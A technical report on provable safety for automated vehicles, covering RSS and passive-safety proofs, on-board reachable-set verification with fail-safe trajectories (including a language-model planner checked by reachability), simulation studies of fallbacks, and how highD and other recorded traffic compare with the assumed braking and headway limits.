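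The distances in the next table were calculated for this report. They assume a robot that travels at 1 m/s among people who move at up to 2 m/s. The robot accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.1 s. The people can brake at 2 m/s² and react within 0.5 s.

| Definition | Assumed of others | Guaranteed | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | They never move | No collisions | 0.7 m |
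| Passive safety | They keep to the top speed | The robot is at rest in any collision | 3.1 m |
| Passive friendly safety | They keep to the top speed and can brake and react as stated | The robot is at rest, and others have room to stop | 5.1 m |
| Passive orientation safety | They keep to the top speed | As passive safety, for obstacles that the robot could see | 3.1 m from visible obstacles |

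These distances suit a delivery robot but not a car. Under the worked example's limits, a car at 10 m/s would have to stay 27 m from every pedestrian who can move at 2 m/s, including those on the pavement. At 20 m/s, among vehicles that could turn towards it at the same speed, it would need 180 m on all sides. Passive orientation safety is closer to what a car needs, and Mitsch and colleagues intend it for structured places such as roads with lanes. If every road user takes responsibility for what lies ahead, no moving vehicle is hit from behind. RSS is based on the same idea.

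The braking fallback for the pull-over manoeuvre can leave a vehicle standing in a motorway lane. In the friendly version, if the drivers behind travel at up to 28 m/s, react within one second and brake at 4 m/s², the lane behind would have to be clear for 126 m when the vehicle comes to rest. The braking rule does not check this.

Mitsch and colleagues also prove versions of passive safety for a robot with imperfect sensors and brakes, which the pull-over proofs don't cover. For the robot in the table, the passive distance rises from 3.1 m to 3.3 m with an error of up to 0.2 m in its own position, to 3.4 m with an error of up to 0.1 m/s in its measured speed, and to 3.8 m with brakes that may deliver only 80 per cent of their force. Each proof needs a firm upper limit on the error, and none helps if the sensors miss an obstacle entirely.

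### Proofs that the robot still makes progress

A robot that never moves is passively safe, so Mitsch and colleagues added proofs that their controllers can get somewhere. The first proof covers a straight lane without obstacles, where the robot has to stop inside a marked region. They proved that some sequence of permitted choices takes the robot into the region and that no sequence takes it past the far end. The region must be longer than the distance the robot covers in one reaction delay plus its stopping distance. With an approach speed of 0.5 m/s and the limits above, the region must be longer than 17.5 cm.

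In the second proof, the robot must cross a road on which one vehicle approaches the same crossing point. The vehicle may accelerate and brake, but its speed never falls below a minimum V_min. The robot drives across first if it would clear the point even if the vehicle accelerated all the way. It may also pass behind if the vehicle will be gone in time even at V_min. Otherwise the robot falls back on passive safety and waits. The proof first shows that the vehicle must eventually pass the crossing, and then that the robot can accelerate across.

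Both theorems show that the robot can arrive, but a controller that delays unnecessarily may satisfy them without the robot ever arriving. To guarantee arrival, Mitsch and colleagues restrict the controller to braking only when it has to, and they prove a deadline. Suppose a robot waits 8 m before the crossing while the other vehicle is 30 m away and may slow to 1 m/s. The vehicle needs at most 30 s to reach the crossing and the robot then needs just over 4 s, so in every permitted run the robot is across after a little more than 34 s.

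The minimum speed serves the same purpose here as in the one-lane example of Eberhart and colleagues, where the front car had to stay above v_min. It would not be enough for a vehicle that has to merge and pull over, because every driver in an unbroken line of traffic in the next lane could stay above the minimum speed while the ego vehicle waited for ever. Mitsch and colleagues mention other assumptions that would help at an intersection, such as a traffic light that limits how long others can block it. A motorway has no equivalent, so a proof of reaching the shoulder would have to assume that a long enough gap appears in time.

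### Reachable sets and the fail-safe trajectory

People worked out each of the proofs above in advance for a single road layout. Matthias Althoff's research group at the Technical University of Munich instead has the vehicle do the verification itself, several times a second, for the current traffic scene. The vehicle calculates a reachable set for every other road user, which contains all the positions that road user could occupy at each future moment, given limits on speed, acceleration and braking.

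These sets start small and grow quickly. The next table gives original figures for a car travelling at 10 m/s that can accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 5 m/s².

| Time ahead | Least distance covered | Greatest distance covered | Length of uncertain stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.4 m | 5.3 m | 0.9 m |
| 1 s | 7.5 m | 11 m | 3.5 m |
| 2 s | 10 m | 24 m | 14 m |
| 3 s | 10 m | 39 m | 29 m |

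Sets based only on physical limits are too large to drive among. An oncoming car on a two-lane road could swerve into the ego vehicle's lane at any moment, and a vehicle that allowed for this could never use the road. The prediction therefore also assumes that others obey traffic rules, such as staying on their side of the road and respecting priority. The ego vehicle then has to avoid only the places others could lawfully reach. Researchers call the resulting guarantee legal safety.

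The vehicle also needs something to do when the sets close in. It always holds a fail-safe trajectory, a complete path and speed plan that it has already verified and that ends at a standstill in a safe place. Each planning cycle works like this:

1. The ordinary planner, which needs no proof, proposes a trajectory for the next few seconds.
2. The vehicle takes the first short stretch of it and calculates a new fail-safe trajectory that starts where the stretch ends.
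3. It checks that neither the stretch nor the new fail-safe trajectory touches any reachable set.
4. If the check succeeds in time, the vehicle drives the stretch and stores the new fail-safe trajectory. If not, it follows the old one.

The argument is again by induction. A vehicle that starts with a verified way out always has one, even if the computer is slow or the planner's proposal is absurd. When one car follows another, the check reproduces the safe following distance, because the rear edge of the front car's reachable set is the path of an emergency stop. The check also works on bends and at junctions for which nobody has derived a formula. *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to urban scenes recorded in real traffic. The vehicle executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner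 that ignored all other road users.

The guarantee no longer covers a road user who breaks a rule that the prediction relied on. For example, a car that crosses a solid line may enter the space that the fail-safe trajectory needs. In the next cycle, the automated vehicle can drop the broken rule from its prediction of that car, which enlarges the car's reachable set, and look for a new fail-safe trajectory. It may find one, particularly if the other car is still some distance away. If not, it can only choose the least dangerous option, without a proof, as under RSS's fifth rule.

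The method also no longer guarantees that the vehicle reaches its goal. With on-board verification, a vehicle pulling over does not have to know in advance where the gap between the leader and the follower will be. It can accelerate towards the gap as long as it could still brake behind the car ahead in its own lane, and it changes lanes only once the check succeeds. However, the check may not succeed before the vehicle passes the mark.

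### A language model that proposes, a reachable set that decides

Almost any kind of planner can be used, because the planner itself needs no proof. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A program describes the scene to the model in words, including the lanes, the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and measures such as the time to collision. The model returns a ranked list of actions, each a pair such as "stop" and "follow the lane".

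Software then translates each pair into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually be true, and adds formal versions of traffic rules. Next it calculates the ego vehicle's own reachable set, the states it could reach while obeying the formula and staying clear of the predicted positions of other road users. The vehicle takes the first action on the list whose set stays non-empty throughout the planning period. If every set becomes empty, or the model responds too late or loses its connection, the vehicle follows a fail-safe trajectory.

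The ego vehicle's set generally cannot be calculated exactly, so Lin and colleagues calculate a slightly larger one. If the larger set is empty, the action is impossible, but a non-empty set does not guarantee that a safe trajectory exists, because all its states could be in the added part. A planner must find a trajectory inside the set to complete the proof. Until then, safety depends on the fail-safe trajectory.

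Lin and colleagues emphasise that the guarantee also depends on how the vehicle predicts what other road users will do. They tested two methods in simulation. Set-based prediction considers all the behaviour that its limits allow, while the alternative uses only the most likely future. With the second method, the check shows that the action is safe if everybody behaves as predicted. This assumption is a more flexible form of the constant-speed assumption, and it fails in the same way when a driver brakes unexpectedly.

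### Guarantees with a stated probability

Some methods replace fixed limits on other drivers with a probability. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, takes any program that predicts where other vehicles will go and measures its errors on a set of recorded drives, the calibration data. With 999 drives and a target of 99 per cent, engineers take the 990th smallest error and keep that much extra distance from each predicted position. If a new drive comes from the same kind of traffic as the recorded ones, its error exceeds this margin with a probability of at most 1 per cent, whatever the prediction program. The method needs no limit on anyone's braking, but the assumption about traffic can fail in another city, in snow, or when people react to the automated vehicle in ways that the recordings do not contain. An error larger than the margin does not have to mean a crash, and the vehicle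 can still brake. Even so, one failure in a hundred drives is far more frequent than fatal accidents with human drivers, and a margin that fails at most once in a million drives would need at least 999,999 recorded ones. The older proofs can also use a probability in place of a fixed limit. Mitsch and colleagues point out that V can be a speed that obstacles stay within only with a known probability, in which case the theorem gives a probability of safety.

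## Simulation: collisions avoided and goals missed

Researchers can measure how often a vehicle with a fallback controller misses its destination by running several controllers through identical simulated traffic and comparing the results. A proof that the fallback controller prevents collisions does not provide this information.

### Three controllers in 2,350 pull-overs

The team that proved the pull-over rule in 2022 also simulated it. For ordinary driving, they used a research planner from Mazda that generated many short candidate paths at each time step and chose one by a score combining safety, progress, traffic law, comfort and the car's physical limits. They tested the planner alone, the planner with collision-avoiding RSS as its fallback, and the planner with goal-aware RSS as its fallback.

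Each vehicle started at 10 or 14 m/s, each of the three other vehicles had five possible starting positions, and the mark was 140, 160 or 180 m ahead. The team excluded combinations in which the follower would run into the leader, leaving 4,500. They then dropped every case in which no goal-aware precondition was true during the first half second, which left 2,350. The other vehicles kept their starting speeds throughout, as the 2022 theorem assumes.

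| | Planner alone | With collision-avoiding RSS | With goal-aware RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that reached the mark | 100% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Runs with an unsafe gap | 12.8% | None or almost none | Very few |
| Average travel time | 15.0 s | 16.2 s | 14.5 s |
| Longest travel time | 27.8 s | 26.6 s | 20.7 s |
| Share of the drive under the fallback | None | 9.8% | 34.6% |
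| Average discomfort (accumulated jerk) | 0.45 m/s² | 0.36 m/s² | 0.80 m/s² |

Even the unprotected planner had no collisions, so the number of collisions does not distinguish the three designs. A car can merge into a very small gap without crashing when everybody holds their speed. The unsafe gaps are more informative. In the worst case, the unprotected planner left less than a fifth of the safe following distance, and a sudden change of speed at that moment could have caused a collision.

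Collision-avoiding RSS removed the unsafe gaps but failed to stop at the mark in about 63 runs. One of these is the case calculated earlier, in which the follower is 5 m behind, the mark is 140 m ahead and RSS blocks every attempt to merge. The planner alone merged in front of the follower and finished in 9.8 s, but with a gap 82 per cent too short. The goal-aware version merged behind the follower and stopped at the mark after 14 s.

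The goal-aware version was also slightly faster on average than the planner alone, which surprised the team. Its proof allows manoeuvres that the planner does not attempt. In the merge worked through earlier, where the follower starts 10 m ahead, it overtook the follower and finished in 11.8 s. The planner alone merged behind and took 15.9 s, and the version with collision-avoiding RSS took 23.3 s. However, the goal-aware version gave a rougher ride, accumulating nearly twice as much uncomfortable jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as the planner alone.

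The 100 per cent in the last column is to be expected, because the team kept only cases in which the goal-aware rule applied at or near the start, and the theorem already guarantees success in such cases. The team expects that no controller could have stopped safely at the mark in the 2,150 discarded cases, for example because the mark was too close, but it did not test this. If a careful driver could have stopped safely at the mark in some of them, the goal-aware rule has a drawback that the table does not show.

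The theorem rules out unsafe gaps, but the goal-aware runs had a few, at most 5.2 per cent too short. The team attributes them to a shortcut in the software. Its fallback made the planner choose the candidate path closest to the proved manoeuvres instead of carrying out those manoeuvres directly, so the simulated controller only approximated the proved one.

### When the leader brakes

In 2023 Eberhart and colleagues simulated the layered design, in which the braking rule backs up the goal-aware controller, and let the other vehicles change speed. They asked three questions:

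1. Does the ego vehicle avoid collisions even if others change speed?
2. Does it reach the mark if nobody changes speed?
3. Can it still reach the mark if somebody does?

The runs varied in the stopping place, the starting positions and speeds, and whether and when other vehicles braked. No run had a collision, and the ego vehicle reached the stopping place in every run in which no other vehicle braked. The theorems already imply the second result for the mathematical model. The simulation shows that, in working software, the extra braking rule did not interfere with the goal-aware controller.

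Two published runs address the third question. In both, the ego vehicle starts at 14 m/s and the others at 10 m/s, with the follower 2 m behind, the leader 30 m ahead and the car ahead at 90 m. The goal-aware controller soon takes over from the planner and accelerates to merge between the follower and the leader. Then the leader brakes at 3 m/s², and the braking rule slows the ego vehicle in lane 1.

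- **Mark at 180 m.** When the leader stopped braking, the goal-aware controller took over again. The same merge was still safe, and the ego vehicle completed it and stopped at the mark.
- **Mark at 120 m.** The leader braked for longer, and afterwards the merge in front of the follower was no longer safe. The goal-aware controller slowed down, merged behind the follower instead and also stopped at the mark.

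By this report's own calculation from the 2022 limits, the ego vehicle needs 14.8 m on each side to merge at 10 m/s, or 29.6 m between the leader and the follower. They start 32 m apart. In the second run the leader braked for two seconds, which reduced the gap to 26 m, too short for a merge at that speed.

These runs also go beyond what the team proved. If the 2022 speed limits applied here too, the leader dropped below the legal minimum as soon as it braked, a case the changing-speed theorem does not cover. The good outcomes suggest that the design tolerates such a violation, at least in these two cases.

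The paper addresses whether the vehicle can still reach its stopping place, but not how often it does. It does not report the number of runs or the share of runs with braking in which the vehicle missed its stopping place. That share would be the most direct measure of how much the fallback keeps the vehicle from reaching its goal. The paper also does not compare these results with the unprotected planner in the same traffic, so it is unclear how many collisions, if any, the braking rule prevented.

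### When the fallback stops for something harmless

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a braking fallback prevents a car from finishing its route. A neural network drives the car using camera images and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A separate safety layer searches the lidar data with a geometric method that provably detects any obstacle tall enough for its distance, provided that the sensors work. If the network has missed an obstacle, the safety layer brakes the car to a standstill.

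To imitate a network that overlooks things, the researchers recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times in two situations:

| | Obstacle in the car's own lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Hit it in every run | No collisions, finished 100% of routes |
| With the braking safety layer | No collisions, finished none | No collisions, finished 10% |
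| With a safety layer that also knows the lanes | No collisions, finished none | No collisions, finished 70% |

The basic safety layer usually stopped for the harmless obstacle in the next lane. The improved layer takes lane positions from the neural network. It brakes hard only for obstacles in the car's own lane and releases the accelerator for those in the next lane. Successful runs took about 15 s, compared with 10.5 s for the network alone.

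The improvement depends on the new assumption that the network detects the lanes correctly. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway, because it may drift into oncoming traffic. But they prove that if lane and obstacle detection fail together, the improved layer can be riskier than the one that stops for everything.

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, every protected run counted as unfinished because the simulation ended once the car stopped. A real car might wait and then steer around the obstacle. The researchers tested a way to avoid the stop in a different simulator, nuPlan, where the safety layer could send the obstacle's position to the planner. With this information, the car completed 29 of 39 routes. It succeeded when the planner began changing lanes before the car was close enough to the obstacle for the safety layer to brake.

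All the obstacles stood still, and the CARLA tests, which produced the figures in the table, had no other traffic. The 10 per cent figure is therefore no evidence of performance in traffic that changes speed. It does show how badly a safe design can perform when its switching condition reacts to harmless events. The pull-over design's test for zero acceleration has a similar weakness.

A fallback that has not been proven safe can also fail to prevent some collisions. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) tested a simplex architecture on one-tenth-scale F1/10 race cars. The architecture's decision module used reachable sets to judge whether a command was safe. In simulation, this setup eliminated collisions for one of three driving controllers and reduced them for the other two. The fallback was a more cautious version of an ordinary racing controller, and the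 researchers note that it is not perfect.

### Checking the route as well as the road

A vehicle can also miss its goal without braking, by driving safely to the wrong place. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* measures this in a simulated motorway task, where the vehicle has to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and arrive before its budget runs out. The researchers corrupted the vehicle's high-level commands to make it skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste its budget. They tested each design in 108 runs with varying traffic.

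Without any safeguard, the vehicle completed 44 per cent of its missions. It also completed 44 per cent with a simplex architecture that checked only driving safety, because that check did not stop the vehicle from safely skipping a checkpoint. When the safeguard also predicted whether the mission would remain possible, the vehicle completed 73 per cent.

How far ahead the safeguard looked made a large difference:

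| Steps predicted | Missions completed | Average interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 |
| 4 | 72% | 5.2 |
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 |

The safeguard that looked one step ahead intervened three times as often as the one that looked four steps ahead, but it failed more missions because it reacted too late to recover. Goal-aware RSS similarly improves on collision-avoiding RSS because its deadline for slowing down makes it act in time.

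Even with earlier warnings, the best design failed in 30 runs. The fallback stepped in each time, but it could only keep to its lane and slow down, which was not enough. Traffic was dense in 21 of the failures, and in 24 the vehicle also broke a driving-safety limit, such as the minimum time to collision. A driver who has noticed the problem still needs a gap to change lanes, and slowing down does not create one.

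This framework has no proof of the kind described in the earlier sections, and the faults were in the vehicle's own commands, not in other drivers' behaviour. Its results therefore support only the narrower conclusion that checking for collisions alone does not ensure that the vehicle reaches its goal, and that a safeguard that checks the goal needs a fallback that can do more than brake.

### Gentler interventions in truck platoons

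A fallback does not have to brake hard. *Provably Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* (Mair and Althoff, 2023) presents one for trucks that drive close together to save fuel and road space. The fallback uses the on-board verification that Althoff's group developed. Ten times a second, each truck checks that an emergency stop would still be safe after one more cycle of its planned acceleration. If the plan fails this check, the truck searches for the highest acceleration that passes. It makes an emergency stop only if none does.

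In one simulation, two trucks approached a vehicle outside their platoon, and that vehicle then braked as hard as it could. There was no collision. The fallback often overrode the rear truck's ordinary controller during the drive, but it rarely braked harder than 1 m/s², a third of the rate in the pull-over tests. Braking this gently would surprise a driver behind much less.

The limits that the trucks assume for one another also determine how much road they use. The next table gives original calculations for two trucks at 25 m/s. The rear truck can brake at 5 m/s² and reacts within 0.1 s, and each truck is 16 m long. The calculations use Mair and Althoff's braking limits but leave out slopes, air resistance and measurement errors, which their protocol includes.

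| What the rear truck knows about the front truck | Smallest safe gap | Trucks per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it assumes braking at up to 12 m/s² | 39.0 m | 1,640 |
| It can brake at 6 m/s² | 12.9 m | 3,110 |
| It has agreed to brake no harder than 5 m/s² | 2.5 m | 4,860 |

The ordinary controller aimed for a gap of 0.3 s, or 7.5 m at this speed. This is shorter than the 12.9 m in the second row, which probably explains why the fallback intervened so often.

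Under the agreement in the third row, the front truck also has to help prevent collisions. Before it agrees to limit its braking, it must check that it could still stop behind the vehicles ahead of it, and drop back if necessary. Mair and Althoff tested this with three trucks and two cars. The vehicles agreed on a common braking limit after about 5 s and then drove much closer together. The truck with the weakest brakes left at 29 s, and the others then agreed on a limit that allowed harder braking. No vehicles collided when the leader made an emergency stop at 80 s.

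The same method does not work in ordinary traffic, because human drivers do not announce a braking limit or promise to respect it. When a human driver cuts in, for up to 4 s, while the truck restores its distance, the protocol assumes that the new vehicle will not brake harder than 1 m/s². If the vehicle brakes harder, the truck revises the assumption at once, but it may already be too close to stop in time. In that case, it can only brake fully and warn the trucks behind.

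### What simulated drivers leave out

Every result above depends on the behaviour the researchers chose for other road users. In the 2022 pull-overs, the other road users never changed speed. In the two published runs of 2023, only the leader braked, always at 3 m/s². Bansal and colleagues used stationary obstacles. These choices are reasonable for a first test, but passing shows only that a design can handle the behaviour its designers thought of.

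The pull-over scene cannot show the most likely harm from a braking fallback, which is a collision from behind. In both published 2023 runs, the ego vehicle braked in lane 1, where the scene has no vehicle behind it. The absence of collisions is therefore good evidence about the vehicles ahead, but no evidence about whether a driver following too closely would hit the ego vehicle when it slows for no visible reason.

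The simulated leader can also hold exactly 10 m/s until the program makes it brake, so it never triggers the fallback by accident, as a real driver's small changes of speed would. Researchers could give the other simulated cars recorded human speeds instead of constant ones and measure how many more stopping places the automated car would miss.

Some details of the other vehicles' behaviour are missing. In the second run of 2023, the leader brakes from 10 to 4 m/s. By this report's calculation, a follower that held 10 m/s would then hit it within 8 s of the start. Either the follower slowed down or the leader sped up again, but neither is described in the written account. Which one happened determines the size of the gap when the ego vehicle merges.

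The 2,350 goal-aware runs also total only about nine and a half hours of driving, at an average of 14.5 s each, which is far too little to estimate a rate of fatal accidents. More simulations would be easy to run, but even millions of hours with the same well-behaved traffic would leave out the drivers who cause accidents.

In stress testing, a program controls the simulated surroundings and searches for conditions that make the automated vehicle fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) uses RSS rules to determine who is responsible for the accidents. Such a search can find a dangerous combination of events that no designer had considered. It cannot show how often accidents would happen, because that also depends on how often real people behave as they do in the simulated accidents.

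Simulation is more reliable for comparing designs than for estimating real-world rates. The three 2022 controllers all faced the same 2,350 situations, so the extra missed stops under collision-avoiding RSS must come from the controller. The percentages do not carry over from one study to another. Completion rates of 10 per cent with a parked obstacle and 97 per cent in a grid of pull-overs reflect different tasks as much as different fallbacks, and neither predicts how often an automated vehicle will end up stranded on a public road.

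## Recorded traffic and standards: whether drivers stay within the assumed limits

The proofs assume limits on how other drivers behave, and recordings of ordinary traffic show whether drivers stay within them. On motorways, many drivers follow more closely than the safe-distance formula allows, and the vehicles ahead of them often slow down. There is less evidence on emergency braking because recordings contain few emergencies.

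### How researchers record traffic

Much recent traffic data comes from drones that hover over a road and film a few hundred metres of it. Software then traces each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration from frame to frame. One widely used set, highD, covers six motorways in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. It contains 110,516 vehicles, 89,139 of them cars, according to Lich, Schlender and colleagues, who analysed it for the car-parts maker Bosch in *Adaptive Distance Control*.

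An overhead camera records vehicles that a car's own sensors would miss behind other traffic. But each vehicle is in view only briefly, so the recordings show little about how one driver behaves over a whole trip. Cars fitted with sensors can record a longer drive, but they capture only the traffic around them.

Researchers often express a gap as a headway, the time the car behind would need to cover it at its current speed. At 100 km/h, a headway of one second is about 28 m.

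### How closely drivers follow

Lich and colleagues found the smallest headway for each car in highD. The most common value was about 0.9 s. About one car in four went below 1.0 s, and one in twelve below 0.6 s. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, a headway of 1.8 s, and risk a fine below 0.9 s.

The German insurers' accident researchers (UDV) filmed 20 stretches of open motorway, half of them accident black spots, for *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024). Of the roughly 140,000 gaps they measured on three-lane sections, about 38 per cent were under two seconds and 12 per cent under one. In the left-hand lane of two-lane sections, more than 60 per cent were under two seconds. Among cars, the share of short gaps grew steadily as traffic got denser.

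The limits in the formula determine how many of these drivers are "too close". The next table gives original calculations for two cars both travelling at 100 km/h.

| Source of the limits | Smallest safe gap | Headway |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction in 0.3 s, both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 8 m | 0.3 s |
| Limits chosen to match the German rule | 48 m | 1.7 s |
| Reaction in 2 s, both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 56 m | 2.0 s |
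| The earlier worked example | 69 m | 2.5 s |
| The pull-over test cases of 2022 | 94 m | 3.4 s |

The second row comes from *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which searched highD for the dangerous situations described in ISO 34502, an international standard on test scenarios. It found 99,656 pairs of cars that were at some point closer than RSS allows, both lengthways and sideways. One car can belong to several pairs, so this count doesn't give the share of drivers who came too close, but it shows that short gaps are routine even with fairly lenient limits.

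The first and third rows come from Althoff and Lösch. *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow* uses American camera recordings from 2005 of 2,442 vehicles on a boulevard and 6,101 on a highway. With a human reaction time of two seconds, 52 per cent of the gaps on the boulevard and 61 per cent on the highway were unsafe. If automated cars had driven exactly as these people did but reacted within 0.3 s, only 3 per cent of the gaps on the boulevard and 1 per cent on the highway would have been unsafe.

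These low shares depend on full braking. At 20 m/s, Althoff and Lösch's automated car needs a gap of 6 m because it brakes as hard as the car ahead. The worked example, with comfortable braking at 4 m/s², needs 40.4 m, nearly the same as the 40 m they calculate for a human driver. Reacting quickly therefore does not make human following distances safe for a car that has to brake gently. The assumed reaction time may also be too short. Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024), in *eRSS-RAMP*, cite an average of 0.83 s from trials of automated vehicles in California, which would raise the 6 m to 16.6 m.

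Two studies report milder results. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared American recordings with the rule of thumb that drivers should stay three seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Drivers fell short by about 10 per cent on average, though the average doesn't show how close the worst of them came. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues found in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* that violations of the RSS rules were not frequent for their data and limits. Part of the difference may be that they checked the whole rule, which a driver still follows by braking in time after getting too close.

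### Why short gaps seldom end in a crash

In an original calculation, a car follows another at 20 m/s with a headway of 0.9 s, or 18 m, and its driver takes two seconds to react before braking at 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 4 m/s², the cars come within 2 m of each other without colliding. If the front car makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it while travelling 16 m/s faster. A short gap therefore usually causes harm only in combination with a hard stop or a late reaction.

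Over many journeys, that combination still occurs. In 2022, German police recorded 23,190 driving errors in motorway accidents with injuries. UDV reports that the most common error, at about 30 per cent, was not keeping enough distance. Its researchers also read the descriptions of 300 injury accidents. Traffic jams appeared in 95 of them, inattention in 38 and emergency braking in only 12, so drivers in these accidents were more often surprised by a queue than by a car making an emergency stop.

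### How hard drivers brake

The braking limit b_max matters most to the one-lane proofs. One way to estimate it is to measure how hard people brake. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, used drone recordings of 1,124 vehicles on a university campus in Aachen with a speed limit of 50 km/h. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle ahead was 2.0 m/s².

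A designer who used this figure as b_max would allow very short gaps. With the other limits of the worked example, an ego vehicle at 50 km/h could follow 1.5 m behind the car ahead, compared with 23 m if b_max is 8 m/s² (original calculation). The sample is too small to support such a limit, because even if nobody in 328 independent cases brakes harder than 2 m/s², the true share of cases with harder braking could still be almost 1 in 100, at 95 per cent confidence.

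The other way is to ask how hard a car can brake. *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, by Weast of Intel and Mobileye, lists braking decelerations for six car models, calculated from published stopping distances. They range from 8.19 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3, so all six can brake harder than the 8 m/s² used in the worked example and the pull-over test cases.

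If the car ahead is the Porsche, the worked example's safe gap rises from 40.4 m to 49.5 m. An ego vehicle that kept only 40.4 m could still stop in time if it braked at 4.8 m/s² instead of 4.

Setting the assumed limits means choosing between what cars can do and what drivers usually do. Königshof, Oboril and colleagues (2022) studied this choice in *A Parameter Analysis on RSS in Overtaking Situations on German Highways*. According to Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, they and Naumann and colleagues used the highD dataset to select limits, and this line of work has produced limits that allow thorough safety checks without holding up traffic. In *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, Huang, Elli and colleagues propose a method for fitting RSS to recordings of everyday driving.

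Fitting the limits to recorded traffic makes the vehicle drive more like the people around it, but it does not show that nobody will brake harder than those limits. Ordinary recordings contain so few emergency stops that a maximum braking rate (b_max) fitted to them mostly describes calm driving, but the proof must also cover rare hard stops.

### Cut-ins and changes of speed

The highD search also found 32,398 pairs of cars that kept a safe distance for at least 0.6 s and then came too close. In 21,941 of these, a car ahead was travelling more slowly, and in 4,091 a car cut in front. Some pairs fit both descriptions. Most of the pairs (28,881) stayed too close for at least 0.6 s.

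Cut-ins often leave an unsafe gap. In the American recordings, the gap behind a car that had just merged was too short for a human driver in 48 per cent of cases on the boulevard and 79 per cent on the highway. For the automated car that reacts in 0.3 s and brakes fully, the shares were 11 and 14 per cent. Many drivers moved into gaps that were already unsafe, so Althoff and Lösch conclude that automated vehicles can hardly prevent unsafe merges. Keeping a shorter gap to discourage merging would not work either. After each unsafe merge, a proof of safe following does not apply until the ego vehicle has restored a safe distance.

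The constant-speed assumption fails even more often. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* cites an earlier count of 26,846 episodes in highD in which the car ahead braked and the gap behind it shrank. That is about one episode for every four vehicles, although each vehicle was in view for only a short distance. An ego vehicle pulling over needs three other vehicles to hold their speed for a comparable time.

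Holding a constant speed is nearly impossible in dense traffic. The German road-design manual, as UDV summarises it, describes traffic above 90 per cent of a road's capacity as unstable, meaning small irregularities can cause a jam. Below 30 per cent of capacity, drivers choose their speed freely, and a car on cruise control may hold it almost exactly. The constant-speed assumption is therefore most realistic on a quiet road, where it is also easiest to find a gap to reach the shoulder.

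Lane changes also make other drivers change speed. In at least 80 per cent of moves to the left on the German motorways, the vehicle behind in the new lane was faster and had to brake to avoid a collision. In about a quarter of all moves to the left, it was at least 20 km/h faster. Even when the merge is safe, as goal-aware RSS requires, the human driver behind may ease off, and that alone breaks the assumption.

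### What remains of a proof when its assumption is false

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes an abstract guarantee, which is true of a mathematical model, from an operational guarantee, which is true of a real system in its surroundings. Under the paper's rule, the abstract guarantee and the assumption together imply the operational one. If the assumption is false, the operational guarantee does not follow, although the vehicle may still be safe.

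The consequences differ between proofs. Tailgating does not affect the one-lane theorem. In ordinary traffic, the theorem stops applying mostly because of cut-ins, since front cars rarely brake harder than b_max or reverse.

The pull-over theorem with a fallback assumes that the vehicle behind keeps the full safe distance, which is about 3.4 s of driving at 28 m/s. UDV found that 35 to 49 per cent of gaps were under two seconds at 100 to 140 km/h, depending on the speed. The assumption is therefore false for at least a third of gaps at these speeds, and for more once gaps between 2 and 3.4 s are counted. The theorem guarantees nothing in those cases. The weaker assumption, that nobody drives into the ego vehicle from behind, is true almost all the time, even of most drivers who follow too closely.

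### Who sets the limits

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, issued IEEE 2846 in 2022. It lists, for common driving scenes, which movements of other road users an automated vehicle has to make assumptions about. Certad and colleagues show how this works:

- For a vehicle ahead in the same lane, the only required limit is its hardest braking.
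- For a vehicle behind, the designer has to state its hardest acceleration and the least it will brake.
- For a pedestrian or cyclist who crosses away from a crosswalk, there are nine limits, including speed, acceleration and how quickly the person can turn.

The standard calls for assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which Certad and colleagues explain as behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Designers still have to find the numbers, as the researchers tried to do with their campus recordings. A full emergency stop clearly meets the definition, even though none appeared in their 328 cases of one vehicle following another.

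Treating the vehicle behind as IEEE 2846 does could also improve the pull-over proof. The standard limits how that driver moves, whereas the proof requires the driver to keep a certain gap for the whole manoeuvre. A proof based on the driver's acceleration, braking and reaction time would need a safe gap only at the start, which the ego vehicle could check before merging.

Intel maintains a free program library for RSS and describes the library's values in *Parameter Discussion* as "only suggestions and open for discussion".

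UN Regulation 157 instead compares the vehicle with a model driver. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how much the choice of model matters. They trained a program to steer other simulated cars into collisions with an automated one, and then asked whether each of three models would have avoided them:

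| Model driver | Share of collisions it would have avoided |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy safety model, which brakes gradually as danger grows | 88.7% |
| Japanese model | 79.7% |
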